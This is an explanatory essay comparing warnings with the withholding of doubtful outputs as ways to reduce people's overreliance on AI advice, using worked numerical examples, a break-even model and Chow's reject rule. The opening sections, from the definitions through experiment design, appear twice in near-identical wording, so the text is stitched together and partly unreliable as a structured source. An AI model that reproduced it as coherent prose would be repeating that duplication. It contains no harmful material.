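# Warning reviewers about unreliable AI outputs or withholding those outputs: which reduces overreliance more

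## Overreliance on AI outputs and the two ways to reduce it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI output that is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed cancer on her own but misses it because she follows wrong advice from an AI system. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point to a real court brief in which lawyers included six case citations that a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) had invented.

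The people who build or deploy AI systems can try to reduce overreliance in two ways. They can warn or teach the reviewer, meaning whoever sees the AI output and makes or approves the final decision, so that she accepts fewer wrong outputs. Or they can keep the outputs most likely to be wrong from reaching her or from counting in the decision. Either method can also lose correct outputs, because a warned reviewer may start rejecting them and a reviewer can't use outputs she never sees. A comparison of the two methods therefore has to start by deciding which outcomes to count.

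### What to count

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, is rejecting a correct output. A reviewer relies appropriately when she accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. These terms describe behavior, which can differ from trust. Schemmer and colleagues point out that you can distrust your bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is your best option. Counting reviewers' decisions therefore measures reliance better than a questionnaire about trust does.

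In this example, the AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and wrong on the other 30. Rejecting an output means choosing the opposite answer, which is correct only when the AI is wrong. The acceptance figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | No remedy | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 63 | 49 | 63 |
| Right outputs rejected | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 21 | 15 | 15 |
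| Wrong outputs rejected | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Overreliance (wrong accepted ÷ all wrong) | 21/30 = 70% | 15/30 = 50% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Underreliance (right rejected ÷ all right) | 7/70 = 10% | 21/70 = 30% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 72 | 64 | 78 |

Both remedies reduce overreliance from 70% to 50%, so that measure alone can't distinguish them. But Remedy A makes the reviewer more doubtful of every output (a *scepticism effect*). She now rejects three times as many right outputs as before, and makes 6 fewer correct decisions than if she had accepted all 100 outputs. Remedy B makes her doubt the wrong outputs more than the right ones (a *sensitivity effect*, here in an unrealistically pure form). In the limiting case of Remedy A, the reviewer rejects everything, which reduces her overreliance to zero but leaves her with only 30 correct decisions.

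Final accuracy alone also doesn't show whether an intervention reduced overreliance. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) work through two hypothetical interventions, again with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and both raise final accuracy from 50% to 60%. Under the first, the reviewer accepts 30 of 100 outputs, all of them right, so overreliance is 0%. Under the second, she accepts 90, including every wrong one, so overreliance is 100%.

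The bare share of outputs accepted is less informative still. If a reviewer accepts 70 of that AI's 100 outputs, Schoeffer and colleagues show, she may get anything from 40 to 100 decisions right, depending on which 70 she picks. If she can't tell right from wrong at all, she should expect 58: she accepts 49 of the 70 right outputs and rejects 9 of the 30 wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws the same line more formally, separating the loss from following the AI too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A remedy needs all three figures: overreliance, underreliance and final accuracy. (How many right outputs a warning can afford to sacrifice for each wrong one it stops is a break-even calculation for the next section.)

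### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system's output without checking it enough. It affects even people who could do better unaided, apparently because doing better takes work, and that work looks optional once an answer is on the screen. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that time and attention are limited, so people fall back on the output when a task demands more than they can give it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, add that people may believe the machine is better, and that they weigh effort against stakes. People overrely less when a mistake would embarrass them in front of their boss than when they are labelling the mood of a tweet. Generated text makes overreliance worse because there is a lot of it and it is slow to check. According to Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate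 reliance on GenAI*, users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

Overreliance is sometimes reasonable. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, she should take the AI's answer. On the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, she will have overrelied by the definition above, even though she made the right decision. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish between systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to spot, and random errors, which don't. If every error were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever is right more often, the human or the AI, and being more cautious would not help her identify the AI's mistakes.

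### Where the remedies act

Warnings and education aim to change how the reviewer uses AI outputs, but she still sees each output and decides what to do with it. Exclusion either withholds the output from her or forbids her to use it. Remedies of each kind differ considerably in how much they leave to the reviewer's judgment and in what someone has to know beforehand.

| Remedy | What the reviewer still has to judge | Who must know what beforehand |
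|---|---|---|
| **Warnings and education** | | |
| General warning ("AI can make mistakes") | Every output, with no hint about which to doubt | Nobody |
| Stated error rate ("wrong in 30 cases out of 100") | Every output, with a hint about how many to doubt | The developer: the error rate on cases like hers |
| Case-level warning ("low confidence in this answer") | The output, and whether to heed the flag | The system: which single outputs are doubtful |
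| Training | Every output, with some knowledge of where the AI fails | The trainer: the kinds of case on which it fails |
| **Exclusion** | | |
| Abstention (the AI gives no answer on doubtful cases) | The whole case, unaided | The system: which single outputs are doubtful |
| Refusal of poor input before the AI runs | The whole case, or how to get better input | The developer: which inputs lead to errors |
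| Evidence shown without the AI's verdict | The whole decision, with the evidence in view | Nobody, if it applies to every case |
| Rule barring an output from the decision | Everything except the barred output | The rule-maker: which class of output is too unreliable |

A general warning is easy to give because it requires no knowledge of which outputs are bad, but it also doesn't help the reviewer identify them. If it produces a sensitivity effect, the reviewer must be distinguishing good outputs from bad ones herself. A stated error rate is more informative, but only if the test cases resemble hers and she understands the figure. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a score of 85% on MMLU, a standard test for language models, is supposed to mean to an ordinary user.

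Case-level warnings and abstention can use the same reliability score and the same cut-off for deciding which outputs are doubtful. With a warning, the reviewer sees the doubtful output with a flag on it, while abstention withholds it. An experimenter can therefore compare the two directly by holding the score fixed and varying only what happens to the flagged cases. If the score wrongly marks a good output as doubtful, a reviewer who sees it with a warning can still decide to use it, which abstention doesn't allow. Neither method catches a *confident error*, a bad output that the system rates as reliable, because it reaches the reviewer without a warning. This is a serious limitation with LLMs in particular, since Ibrahim and colleagues report that computing reliable uncertainty for them is harder than it was for earlier predictive systems.

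The other remedies don't depend on that score, so they have some chance against confident errors. Refusing poor input, such as a blurred scan, requires only a check on the input. Showing the evidence without the verdict leaves the reviewer no verdict that she might wrongly accept, although a misleading selection of evidence could still steer her. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) calls an AI in this role an "Analyzer" and reports that it lowered both overreliance and underreliance when the AI performed poorly. A bar on use is the least selective remedy, since it removes a whole class of outputs, including correct ones. In a weaker version, the reviewer has already seen the output and is required to disregard it, which depends on her self-control almost as much as a warning does.

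When an AI system abstains, someone else has to take the case. Handing the case to a human because the AI is judged less reliable on it is usually called *deferral*. Deferral helps only if the human does better on those cases without the AI's answer than with it, and cases that are hard for the AI may well be hard for the human too.

Some remedies neither warn reviewers about unreliable outputs nor withhold them. Examples are explanations of the AI's reasoning and "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think before they agree with the AI.

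### How experiments test a remedy

In the standard experiment, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Psychologists developed this design to study human advice and called it the *judge-advisor system*. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Schemmer and colleagues used it with 200 participants, who each judged 16 hotel reviews. For each review, participants said whether it was genuine or fake, saw the AI's classification, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong.

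The first answer reveals whether the AI changed anything. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that matter when person and AI disagree: a person who was right either keeps her answer (correct self-reliance) or gives it up for the AI's wrong one (overreliance in a strict sense), and a person who was wrong either switches to the AI's right answer (correct AI reliance) or holds on to her mistake (incorrect self-reliance). Two ratios summarise them, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out as follows:

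- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

RSR and RAIR both equal 1 for a perfect reviewer. Suppose the reviewer in the "no remedy" column of the first table had answered alone beforehand and got 70 cases right. Of the 30 cases with wrong advice, say she had been right on 18, then kept her answer on 9 and gave it up on 9. Her RSR is 9/18, or 0.5. On the other 12, the AI confirmed her own mistake. Of the 70 cases with right advice, say she had been wrong on 18 and switched to the AI's answer on 11. Her RAIR is 11/18, or about 0.61.

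Her overreliance is 70% if we count every wrong output she accepted (21 of 30), and 50% if we count only the cases in which she gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (9 of 18). It is 25% under a formula from Raees and Papangelis, which divides those same 9 cases by all 36 initial disagreements. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten used the first, broad count, ten used the second, strict one, and two used a third scheme. Raw overreliance rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the denominators. The strict count is better for measuring whether the AI's outputs led people to abandon right answers, and the broad count is better for measuring how many wrong outputs people accepted.

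Schoeffer and colleagues object to this design because many real jobs have no separate unaided stage, and because people may anchor on their first guess. They prefer to show the advice at once, although researchers then can't learn what the person would have said alone. I'd also expect answering first to understate automation bias, since participants have already done the work they might otherwise have skipped.

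## Overreliance on AI outputs and the two ways to reduce it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed cancer on her own but misses it because she follows wrong advice from an AI system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe a real incident in which lawyers submitted a court brief containing six case citations that a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) had invented.

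People who build or deploy AI systems can try to reduce overreliance in two ways. They can warn or teach the reviewer, the person who sees the AI output and makes or approves the final decision, so that she accepts fewer wrong outputs. Or they can withhold the outputs most likely to be wrong, or keep them from counting in the decision. A warned reviewer may start rejecting good outputs too, and withholding outputs means losing some that were right. Comparing the two methods therefore requires first deciding what to count.

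### What to count

Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct output. A reviewer relies appropriately when she accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. These terms describe what people do, regardless of how they feel about the system. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, you can distrust your bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is your best option. Counting reviewers' decisions therefore measures reliance better than a questionnaire about trust does.

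Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and wrong on the other 30. Because there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who rejects a wrong output makes the correct decision, and one who rejects a right output makes a mistake. The acceptance figures in this example are hypothetical.

| | No remedy | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 63 | 49 | 63 |
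| Right outputs rejected | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 21 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Overreliance (wrong accepted ÷ all wrong) | 21/30 = 70% | 15/30 = 50% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Underreliance (right rejected ÷ all right) | 7/70 = 10% | 21/70 = 30% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 72 | 64 | 78 |

Measuring only overreliance would hide the difference between the two remedies, since both reduce it from 70% to 50%. Remedy A makes the reviewer more doubtful of every output (a *scepticism effect*). She rejects three times as many right outputs as before, and makes 6 fewer correct decisions than if she had accepted all 100 outputs without looking. Remedy B makes her doubt the wrong outputs more than the right ones (a *sensitivity effect*, here in an unrealistically pure form). In the limiting case of Remedy A, the reviewer rejects everything, so her overreliance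 is zero but she gets only 30 decisions right.

Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether an intervention reduced overreliance. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) describe two hypothetical interventions that both raise final accuracy from 50% to 60%, with an AI that is right 70% of the time. Under the first, the reviewer accepts 30 of 100 outputs, all of them right, so overreliance is 0%. Under the second, she accepts 90, including all 30 wrong ones, so overreliance is 100%.

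The share of outputs accepted is even less informative. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a reviewer who accepts 70 of that AI's 100 outputs may get anywhere from 40 to 100 decisions right, depending on which 70 she accepts. If she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, she should expect to get 58 right, because she would accept 49 of the 70 right outputs and reject 9 of the 30 wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction more formally. It separates the loss caused by following the AI too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Judging a remedy therefore requires measuring overreliance, underreliance and final accuracy together. A warning may lead reviewers to reject some right outputs, and how many such rejections are acceptable depends on how often the AI is right.

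### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system's output without checking it enough. It affects even people who could do better unaided, probably because doing better takes work, and the work looks optional once an answer is on the screen. People have limited time and attention, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, and fall back on the output when a task demands more than they can give. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people also overrely because they believe the machine is better and because they weigh effort against stakes. They overrely less on an email to their boss than when labelling the mood of a tweet. Generated text makes overreliance worse because there is a lot of it and checking it is slow. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* that users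 often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

Some overreliance is sensible. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, she should take the AI's answer. On the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, she will have overrelied by the definition above, even though she made the right decision. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might spot, and random ones. If every error were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI, and being more cautious would not help her identify the AI's errors.

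### Where the remedies act

Warnings and education aim to change how the reviewer treats an AI output, but she still sees it and decides what to do with it. Exclusion prevents her from seeing the output or forbids her to use it. Within each approach, the remedies differ considerably in how much they leave to her judgment and in what someone must know before applying them.

| Remedy | What the reviewer still has to judge | Who must know what beforehand |
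|---|---|---|
| *Warnings and education* | | |
| General warning ("AI can make mistakes") | Every output, with no hint about which to doubt | Nobody |
| Stated error rate ("wrong in 30 cases out of 100") | Every output, with a hint about how many to doubt | The developer: the error rate on cases like hers |
| Case-level warning ("low confidence in this answer") | The output, and whether to heed the flag | The system: which single outputs are doubtful |
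| Training | Every output, with some knowledge of where the AI fails | The trainer: the kinds of case on which it fails |
| *Exclusion* | | |
| Abstention (the AI gives no answer on doubtful cases) | The whole case, unaided | The system: which single outputs are doubtful |
| Refusal of poor input before the AI runs | The whole case, or how to get better input | The developer: which inputs lead to errors |
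| Evidence shown without the AI's verdict | The whole decision, with the evidence in view | Nobody, if it applies to every case |
| Rule barring an output from the decision | Everything except the barred output | The rule-maker: which class of output is too unreliable |

A general warning is easy to give because it doesn't identify which outputs are bad. If it produces a sensitivity effect, the reviewer has to tell good outputs from bad on her own. A stated error rate is more informative, but only if the test cases resemble hers and she understands the figure. Ibrahim and colleagues wonder what a score of 85% on MMLU, a standard test for language models, means to an everyday user.

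Case-level warnings and abstention can both work by scoring each output for reliability and using a cut-off to pick out the doubtful ones. A warning shows the reviewer the doubtful output with a flag, while abstention withholds it. They are the cleanest pair to compare because an experimenter can hold the scores fixed and vary only what happens to the doubtful cases. If a good output is wrongly scored as doubtful, a reviewer who sees it with a flag can still accept it, which abstention doesn't allow. Neither remedy catches a *confident error*, a bad output that the system rates as reliable. LLMs are especially vulnerable to this problem because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for them than for earlier predictive systems.

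The other remedies don't depend on that score, so they have some chance of working against confident errors. Refusing poor input, such as a blurred scan, requires only a check on the input. Showing the reviewer the evidence without the verdict leaves her no verdict to wrongly accept, although a misleading selection of evidence could still influence her. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) calls an AI in this role an "Analyzer" and found that it lowered both overreliance and underreliance when the AI performed poorly. A bar on use is the least selective remedy because it removes a whole class of outputs, including correct ones. In a weaker version, the reviewer has already seen the output and a rule requires her to disregard it, which depends on her self-control almost as much as a warning does.

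Whenever an AI abstains, someone else has to take the case. Handing it to a human because the AI is less reliable there is called *deferral*. Deferral helps only if the human does better on those cases without the AI's answer than with it, and cases that are hard for the AI may well be hard for the human too.

Besides warning reviewers or withholding outputs, remedies for overreliance include explaining the AI's reasoning and using "cognitive forcing" designs that push people to think before they agree.

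### How experiments test a remedy

In the standard experiment, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Researchers first used this design to study human advice and called it the *judge-advisor system*. Raees and Papangelis found multi-step versions of it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. In one of these studies, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people each judge 16 hotel reviews. For each review, participants said whether it was genuine or fake, saw the AI's classification, and could then change their answer.

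The first answer reveals whether the advice changed anything. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes for cases in which person and AI disagree. A person who was right either keeps her answer (correct self-reliance) or gives it up for the AI's wrong one (overreliance in a strict sense). A person who was wrong either switches to the AI's right answer (correct AI reliance) or holds on to her mistake (incorrect self-reliance). Two ratios summarise them, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes them in this form:

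- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Both equal 1 for a perfect reviewer. To see how much the definitions matter, suppose the reviewer with no remedy had first answered alone and got 70 cases right. Of the 30 cases with wrong advice, say she had answered 18 correctly and then gave up her answer on 9 of them. On the other 12 of the 30, the advice matched her own mistake. Of the 70 cases with right advice, say she had answered 18 incorrectly, then switched to the advice on 11 and kept her answer on 7. Her RSR is then 9/18, or 0.5, and her RAIR is 11/18, or about 0.61.

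Her overreliance is 70% on the broad count, which includes every wrong output she ended up accepting (21 of 30). It is 50% on the strict count, which includes only the cases in which she abandoned a right answer (9 of 18). A formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides those 9 cases by all 36 initial disagreements, which yields 25%. Her behaviour is the same in all three calculations. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten used the broad count, ten used the strict one, and two used another scheme. Raw overreliance rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking their denominators. The strict count is better for measuring whether the advice made anybody's answer worse, and the broad count is better for measuring how many wrong outputs people accepted.

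The design has weaknesses. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real jobs have no separate unaided stage, and that people may anchor on their first guess. They prefer to show the advice at once, although this means never learning what the person would have answered alone. Having participants answer first probably also understates automation bias, because they have already done work they might otherwise have skipped. Nearly all the participants in these studies were lay people or online crowd workers, who may not behave like physicians. The design also assumes that an output is either right or wrong and that the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, which fits a cancer screen much better than a ten-paragraph LLM answer with one bad citation.

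A test of a remedy needs at least three groups: people working without AI, people with the AI and no remedy, and people with the AI and the remedy. The difference between the two AI groups is the effect of the remedy. Passi and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce overreliance sometimes increase it. The group without AI shows whether people do better with the AI and the remedy than they do alone. Under Remedy A, a reviewer who gets 70 decisions right alone gets 64 right with the AI. An experiment without the no-AI group would show a 20-point fall in overreliance but not that she does better alone. Results should also be compared with the AI's accuracy on its own. Schemmer and colleagues ask for a result better than both the human alone and the AI alone, which their own participants did not achieve.

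When a system withholds outputs, the overreliance rate on the remaining ones can hide the benefit. Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are wrong and a reviewer accepts 70% of the wrong outputs she sees. If the system withholds 10 wrong outputs and 10 right ones, she accepts 14 wrong outputs instead of 21, but her overreliance rate is still 70% (14 of 20), so withholding appears not to help. Counting withheld outputs as rejections would overstate the benefit, because an AI that never answered would score perfectly. Someone still has to decide the 20 withheld cases, so the final accuracy should include the reviewer's unaided answers on them.

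## What a simple model predicts for warnings and for exclusion

An old argument implies that withholding an AI output should never help. An ideal reasoner can ignore information she has no use for, so extra information can't make her decisions worse on average if she gives up nothing to get it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

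The proof compares two plans. Without the new evidence, the reasoner picks the single act that is best on average over everything the evidence might have shown. With the evidence, she picks the best act separately for each thing it might show. In symbols,

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

where f(j,k) is the expected utility of act j if the evidence turns out to be k, weighted by the probability of k. The two sides are equal only when the evidence would never change what she does.

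Suppose an insurance reviewer expects 60 of every 100 claims to be genuine. With no other information, she approves them all and gets 60 right. A weak AI then labels each claim "genuine" or "fake" and is right 55% of the time on both kinds. It labels 49 claims "fake", of which 27 are genuine and 22 are fake. Since most of those 49 are genuine, she still approves them all and gets 60 right, the same as without the AI. If the AI were right 80% of the time, she would follow its labels and get 80 right.

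*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) builds a method for choosing which AI outputs to show people, and the best choice is to show everything when the reviewer reasons correctly, puts in fixed effort and has independent information of her own. Exclusion can help real people because they may give outputs the wrong weight, or because seeing an output may lead them to skip work they would otherwise have done. Even a perfectly rational reviewer may skip work if the AI is usually right, accepting a few extra errors in order to go home earlier, though the patient might prefer that she do the work.

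Withholding unreliable outputs can help even a perfect reasoner if she can't tell which outputs are unreliable. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of 800 cases and 50% of another 200, and she gets 75% right alone. If she knows only that the AI is right 86% of the time overall, she follows it everywhere and gets 860 right. If the system withholds its outputs on the 200, she gets 760 right on the others and 150 right on those, for a total of 910. Exclusion helps her by revealing which outputs are unreliable. Flagging the 200 would help her just as much, because she would ignore the flagged outputs. So for an ideal reasoner, a case-level warning is always at least as good as exclusion, and any argument for exclusion over a warning has to rest on how people actually behave.

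### The break-even rule

Compare a reviewer who sees an output with the same reviewer working alone. When the output is right, seeing it raises her accuracy by *g* percentage points. When it is wrong, seeing it lowers her accuracy by *l* points. If the output is right with probability *p*, showing it changes her accuracy on average by

pg − (1 − p)l

which is positive only when

p > l ÷ (g + l).

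If g and l are equal, showing the output helps on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong. But l may well be larger than g. For example, if a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, a right output can raise their accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, while a wrong one can lower it by up to 90.

In the previous section's example, the reviewer with no remedy went from 52 correct answers to 63 on the 70 cases with right advice, so g is 11/70, or about 16 points. On the 30 cases with wrong advice, she went from 18 to 9, so l is 9/30, or 30 points. Her break-even point is therefore about 66%. The AI was right 70% of the time, just above that, so it raised her total only from 70 to 72.

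In the model, a warning with a pure scepticism effect multiplies g and l by the same factor k, between 0 and 1. The effect of showing the output becomes k(pg − (1 − p)l), and the break-even point doesn't change because k cancels. A warning of this kind is therefore never the best choice, since the reviewer would do better without the warning if the outputs help on average, and better without the outputs if they hurt on average. At most, it is a hedge for a designer who doesn't know whether the outputs help or hurt.

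To do better than that, a warning has to reduce l proportionally more than g, which is the sensitivity effect. For each point it takes off g, it must take more than p/(1 − p) points off l, where p is the AI's accuracy, or the reviewer would have been better off without the warning. That threshold is 1 point at 50% accuracy and 19 points at 95%.

### A worked example

Suppose the same AI, right on 95% of 800 cases and 50% of another 200, assists a more ordinary reviewer for whom g is 10 points and l is 20. These figures are all hypothetical. Her break-even point is 20/30, or about 67%, so showing her the outputs helps on the 800 cases and hurts on the 200. The table counts correct decisions gained and lost compared with having no AI.

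| Remedy | Gained from right outputs | Lost to wrong outputs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything, no warning | 86 | 28 | 58 |
| General warning that halves all influence | 43 | 14 | 29 |
| Withhold the 200 | 76 | 8 | 68 |
| Case-level warning that halves influence on the 200 | 81 | 18 | 63 |
| Case-level warning that leaves g = 8 and l = 5 on the 200 | 84 | 13 | 71 |

The first row is calculated from 860 right outputs that each add 0.10 of a correct decision and 140 wrong ones that each take away 0.20. The general warning halves the loss from wrong outputs, from 28 correct decisions to 14, which is less than the 18 lost under the first case-level warning. It is still the worst remedy in the table by a wide margin, because most outputs were right and the warning makes the reviewer use those less too.

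Withholding the 200 outputs loses the reviewer 10 correct decisions that right outputs would have produced and prevents 20 errors that wrong outputs would have caused, a net gain of 10. The case-level warning that halves the outputs' influence achieves exactly half that gain. As long as the warning only makes the reviewer more sceptical, strengthening it cannot raise the result above 68.

The warning in the last row beats exclusion. On the 200 flagged cases, it turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 3, because the reviewer now rejects many of the wrong outputs while still using most of the right ones. A sensitivity effect has to be large enough to do this. If the warning had left g at 6 and l at 8, she would have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the net gain would have been 66, still less than with exclusion. On cases where the AI is right half the time, a warning beats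 exclusion only if g ends up larger than l.

This is hard for the reviewer because the system flagged these outputs when it couldn't separate the right ones from the wrong ones, so she needs information the system lacks. She may have it if she can examine the patient or look up the citation. If she has only the same blurred scan, it is less clear where her sensitivity would come from.

### The errors that exclusion leaves in place

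Withholding the 200 outputs does nothing about the other 800 cases, on which the AI makes 40 confident errors. Because of these errors, the reviewer makes 8 fewer correct decisions. A case-level warning doesn't flag these errors either. Of the remedies in the example, only a general warning addresses them, though training, which the example doesn't include, might also do so.

But a general warning that reaches the confident errors also weakens the influence of correct outputs. If it halves all influence on the 800, it saves 4 of the 8 lost decisions and gives up 38 of the 76 gained ones. At 95% accuracy there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, and l is only 20 points. Even a warning that completely removed the harm from confident errors would do more harm than good if it lowered g by slightly more than one point. Training could do better in theory, because it can teach the reviewer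 which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, so that she doubts only a small part of the 800. This requires the confident errors to have a pattern that someone has noticed.

### Where to set the cut-off

Abstention in AI systems, where a machine can decline to answer, originated in early work on character recognition and is now called a *reject option* by computer scientists. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) treated reading characters as a decision problem. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimal rule for rejecting a case and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

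In the simplest model, a correct answer has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should answer only when p is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it answers only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. With two possible answers, c has to be below 0.5, because otherwise rejecting is never better than choosing the more likely answer.

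The break-even rule reduces to Chow's rule when the reviewer accepts every output she sees. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time alone. A right output then raises her accuracy by 20 points and a wrong one lowers it by 80, so the break-even point is 80%. An output is worth showing only if the AI is more accurate on it than she is, and the penalty for withholding an output is her own error rate. Real reviewers accept some outputs and reject others, so their break-even point can be higher or lower, and a developer who sets the cut-off from the AI's accuracy alone may put it in the wrong place.

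Chow's rule only requires the filter to sort outputs correctly into those above and below the cut-off. With a cut-off at 80%, for example, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. In the worked example, the cut-off is 67%. But Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. They suggest a separate cut-off for each class, which in cancer screening would mean one for "cancer" and another for "no cancer". In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) also consider the rule unsuitable when the confidence scores are only estimates, as they nearly always are in practice.

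The worked example assumes a filter that separates the two groups perfectly. If the filter instead withheld 200 outputs at random, 86% of them would be right and the net gain would fall from 58 to about 46. Flagging the same 200 with a warning that halves their influence would reduce the gain only to about 52. Because a warning only partly reduces an output's influence, bad filters do less harm and good filters do less good when used for warnings than when used for exclusion. Exclusion is better than showing everything as long as fewer than two-thirds of the withheld outputs are right.

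Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary classifier learns the boundary between "cancer" and "no cancer", so its confidence can be low near that boundary and high on a strange case far from it. A filter based on confidence can therefore miss errors on unfamiliar cases. A separate check for unfamiliar input could catch some of the 40 errors that the first filter missed. It would also withhold some correct outputs, and the break-even rule applies to those in the same way.

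### What else the model leaves out

The model counts correct decisions but not the time they take. If each of the 200 withheld cases takes the reviewer three extra minutes, exclusion adds ten hours of work for 10 more correct decisions than showing everything. That might be worthwhile in a cancer clinic but not in a mail room. Warnings also take time if reviewers heed them. The extra checking may raise g, since a reviewer who looks harder can be right more often whatever the AI told her, and the model's scepticism factor doesn't account for this.

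The model also assumes that scepticism stops at zero, where the reviewer decides as if she had never seen the output. But a warning can also make her reject correct outputs that she would have agreed with by herself, as she did under Remedy A in the previous section, and such a warning does worse than withholding everything.

More seriously, the model omits that withholding some outputs may change how people treat the rest. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), online workers estimated how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release, at first without advice. One group then always saw an algorithm's estimate, and another saw it only on randomly chosen cases. On the paper's measure of influence, the advice scored 0.32 in the first group and 0.77 in the second. The advice was no better in the second group, since the algorithm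 was the same and the cases were chosen at random, so people seem to have taken it more seriously because they saw it less often.

In the worked example, this could go either way. If withholding the 200 doubled both g and l on the other 800, the net gain would double from 68 to 136, although confident errors would now cause 16 wrong decisions. But if the reviewer decides that a system showing only confident outputs needs no checking, and l rises while g doesn't, withholding loses its whole advantage over showing everything once l on the 800 reaches 45 points.

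### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

Safety engineers prefer to deal with product hazards in a set order, which Laughery and Wogalter, in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, describe as design, guard and warn. A manufacturer should first try to design the hazard out, for example by replacing a flammable propellant in hair spray. If that isn't feasible, it should keep people away from the hazard, for example by making a punch press run only when the operator presses a separate switch with each hand. Warnings come third, and Laughery and Wogalter group training with them because both are meant to inform people and influence what they do.

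This order is based on reliability. People may not notice or understand a warning, and those who do understand it may carry on regardless. *Mitigating Product Hazards via User Warnings Alone* gives the same reason, that warnings offer "a lesser guarantee of success". Guards can also fail because people can remove them, as In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"* points out.

Improving an AI model corresponds to design, and withholding its doubtful outputs is a kind of guard. The argument about reliability carries over well, because a withheld output can't mislead anyone, whereas the effect of a warning depends on who reads it. Suppose a designer thinks her case-level warning will produce either the sensitivity effect in the table (a net gain of 71) or mere scepticism (63). Exclusion gives her 68, so the warning has a higher expected gain only if she is more than 62.5%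 confident of the sensitivity effect.

Unlike a sharp edge, AI outputs are often useful, so the hierarchy's assumption that the hazard is worthless doesn't carry over. If the hazard were worthless, g would be zero in the model, the break-even point would be 100%, and removal would always be better. In the worked example, removing all the outputs would lose a net gain of 58. The hierarchy applies to outputs below the break-even point but gives bad advice about those above it.

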